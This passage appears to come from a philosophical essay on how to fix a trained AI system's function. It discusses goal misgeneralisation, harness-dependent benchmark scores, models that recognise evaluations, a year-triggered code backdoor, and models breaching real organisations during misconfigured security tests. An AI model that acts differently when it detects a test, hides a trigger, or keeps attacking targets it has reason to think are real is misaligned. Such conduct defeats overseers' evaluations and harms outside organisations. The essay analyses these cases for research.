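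In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training had only ever rewarded reaching something that was both yellow and a line, so the training history doesn't show whether the colour or the shape was supposed to matter. Langosco and colleagues say only that choosing the gem is a failure *if* the agent is meant to collect lines.

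The possible standards for a trained system give different verdicts on the coin and on Williams's example:

| What fixes the normal context | "Warsaw" after the capital has moved | Running past the moved coin |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | a success, since most people still write it | undecided, since the coin was always at the end |
| The training objective | a success after pre-training alone, possibly an error after RLHF | a failure, since only the coin earned a reward |
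| Deployment | an error if people use the model to look up facts | depends on whether the user wants coins or finished levels |
| The developers' intention | an error if they wanted a truthful assistant | a failure by the rules of the game, but the result the experimenters were looking for |

The last entry is a problem for anyone who uses intentions to determine a system's function. Langosco and colleagues wanted to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, so an agent that always found the coin would have been useless to them. The designers of the original game would have wanted the same network to always find the coin.

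### One model and two scores

A system can also appear more or less capable depending on its surroundings. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI models can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. A model needs a *harness*, software that passes it information about the environment, carries out its actions and manages what it can look back on. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

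Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes a system's *performance*, its score on a particular test, from its *capability*, the underlying ability that helps explain its scores. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read, but that wouldn't show it had no intelligence. Similarly, Astra's lower score may partly reflect how the standard harness handles its past observations, and its higher score may partly reflect work that the other harness does for it.

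Whether these are two scores for one system depends on where we draw its boundary, which is no more obvious here than in a person or a fly. If the system is the network alone, the harness is part of its surroundings, and the same system did much better in one setting than in the other. If the harness is part of the system, the foundation tested two different systems.

Which score to use can depend on the purpose of the comparison. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models from different companies, but a customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's software may learn more from the other score. Burden sees the point of an evaluation as predicting how a system will perform outside it, so a test needs to resemble the conditions the evaluator wants to know about.

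### Systems that can recognise a test

Nothing inside Harman's radar aimer depends on whether the planes are real, so engineers can learn from bench tests how it will behave in the field, as long as it responds to the same signals in the same way in both places.

Some machines behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to control their pollution fully only during it. Engineers who used the test to judge how the cars behaved on the road would have been badly misled. Language models can have the same problem without anyone programming it, because the text they receive often contains clues about where it came from. A test request, for example, may mention an implausible company or offer a suspiciously convenient chance to break a rule.

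Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. For a random pair of one test and one real case, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a simple human baseline and 50 per cent for guessing. Both people and models did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a series of actions than on chats.

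Needham and colleagues asked the models directly, so their result shows that models can recognise tests, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether it affects their behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published evidence on both points in September 2025 in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In one experimental training run, signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The more aware models were of being tested, the less often they acted covertly. The researchers had been training models not to act covertly, and they couldn't rule out that some of the apparent improvement came from the models' awareness of the tests.

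A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to its evaluation awareness, because the model might respond to the clues without mentioning them. Barez and colleagues say that the problem is often hard to detect from outputs alone. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Researchers later trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity that predicted almost perfectly whether the behaviour was about to be triggered.

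The classifier's success shows that an internal account can reveal what ordinary tests miss. A complete description of Hubinger and colleagues' models would include both responses, one for each year, just as a complete description of the Volkswagen software would include the part that detected the test. Evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for inferring a system's function from a sample of its behaviour. It doesn't show that two systems could be alike inside and differ in function. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour, and someone unfamiliar with the experiment would still have needed to know why the year mattered.

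Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to say which context is normal. People who test a radar aimer treat the field as its normal context and the bench as a substitute. A language model, however, may have spent much of its later training on tasks graded by a program or a person. If the normal context is the one where a behaviour was established, a graded test could be more normal for the model than a customer's office. Customers and developers would reject that standard, because they want the model to behave well in the office.

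### When the test is real

The opposite mistake is to treat a real situation as a test. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, with some of the break-ins occurring as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The tests were misconfigured, so activity meant to stay inside them reached other people's computers.

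In a properly isolated test, a model's commands go to computers that exist only for the exercise. The same commands can have the same internal causes when they go to computers outside the test. A complete record of the model's internal operation might show how it chose its targets and what it took them to be, but it wouldn't show whether they belonged to a real organisation. To find that out, an investigator would have to examine the network connections and the computers that the commands reached.

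The developers' intention doesn't change what happened to those organisations. Judged by that intention, the normal context was a closed exercise in which a successful break-in would have been a good result. Someone who knew only that context would have given a high score to what an outsider would have recorded as a crime. If a model also took its targets to be part of the exercise, its mistake was like that of Harman's traveller on Twin Earth, who applies the concept of water from Earth to an ocean of a different liquid. If it had evidence that the targets were real and continued anyway, the misconfigured test would explain how it reached them but not why it continued.
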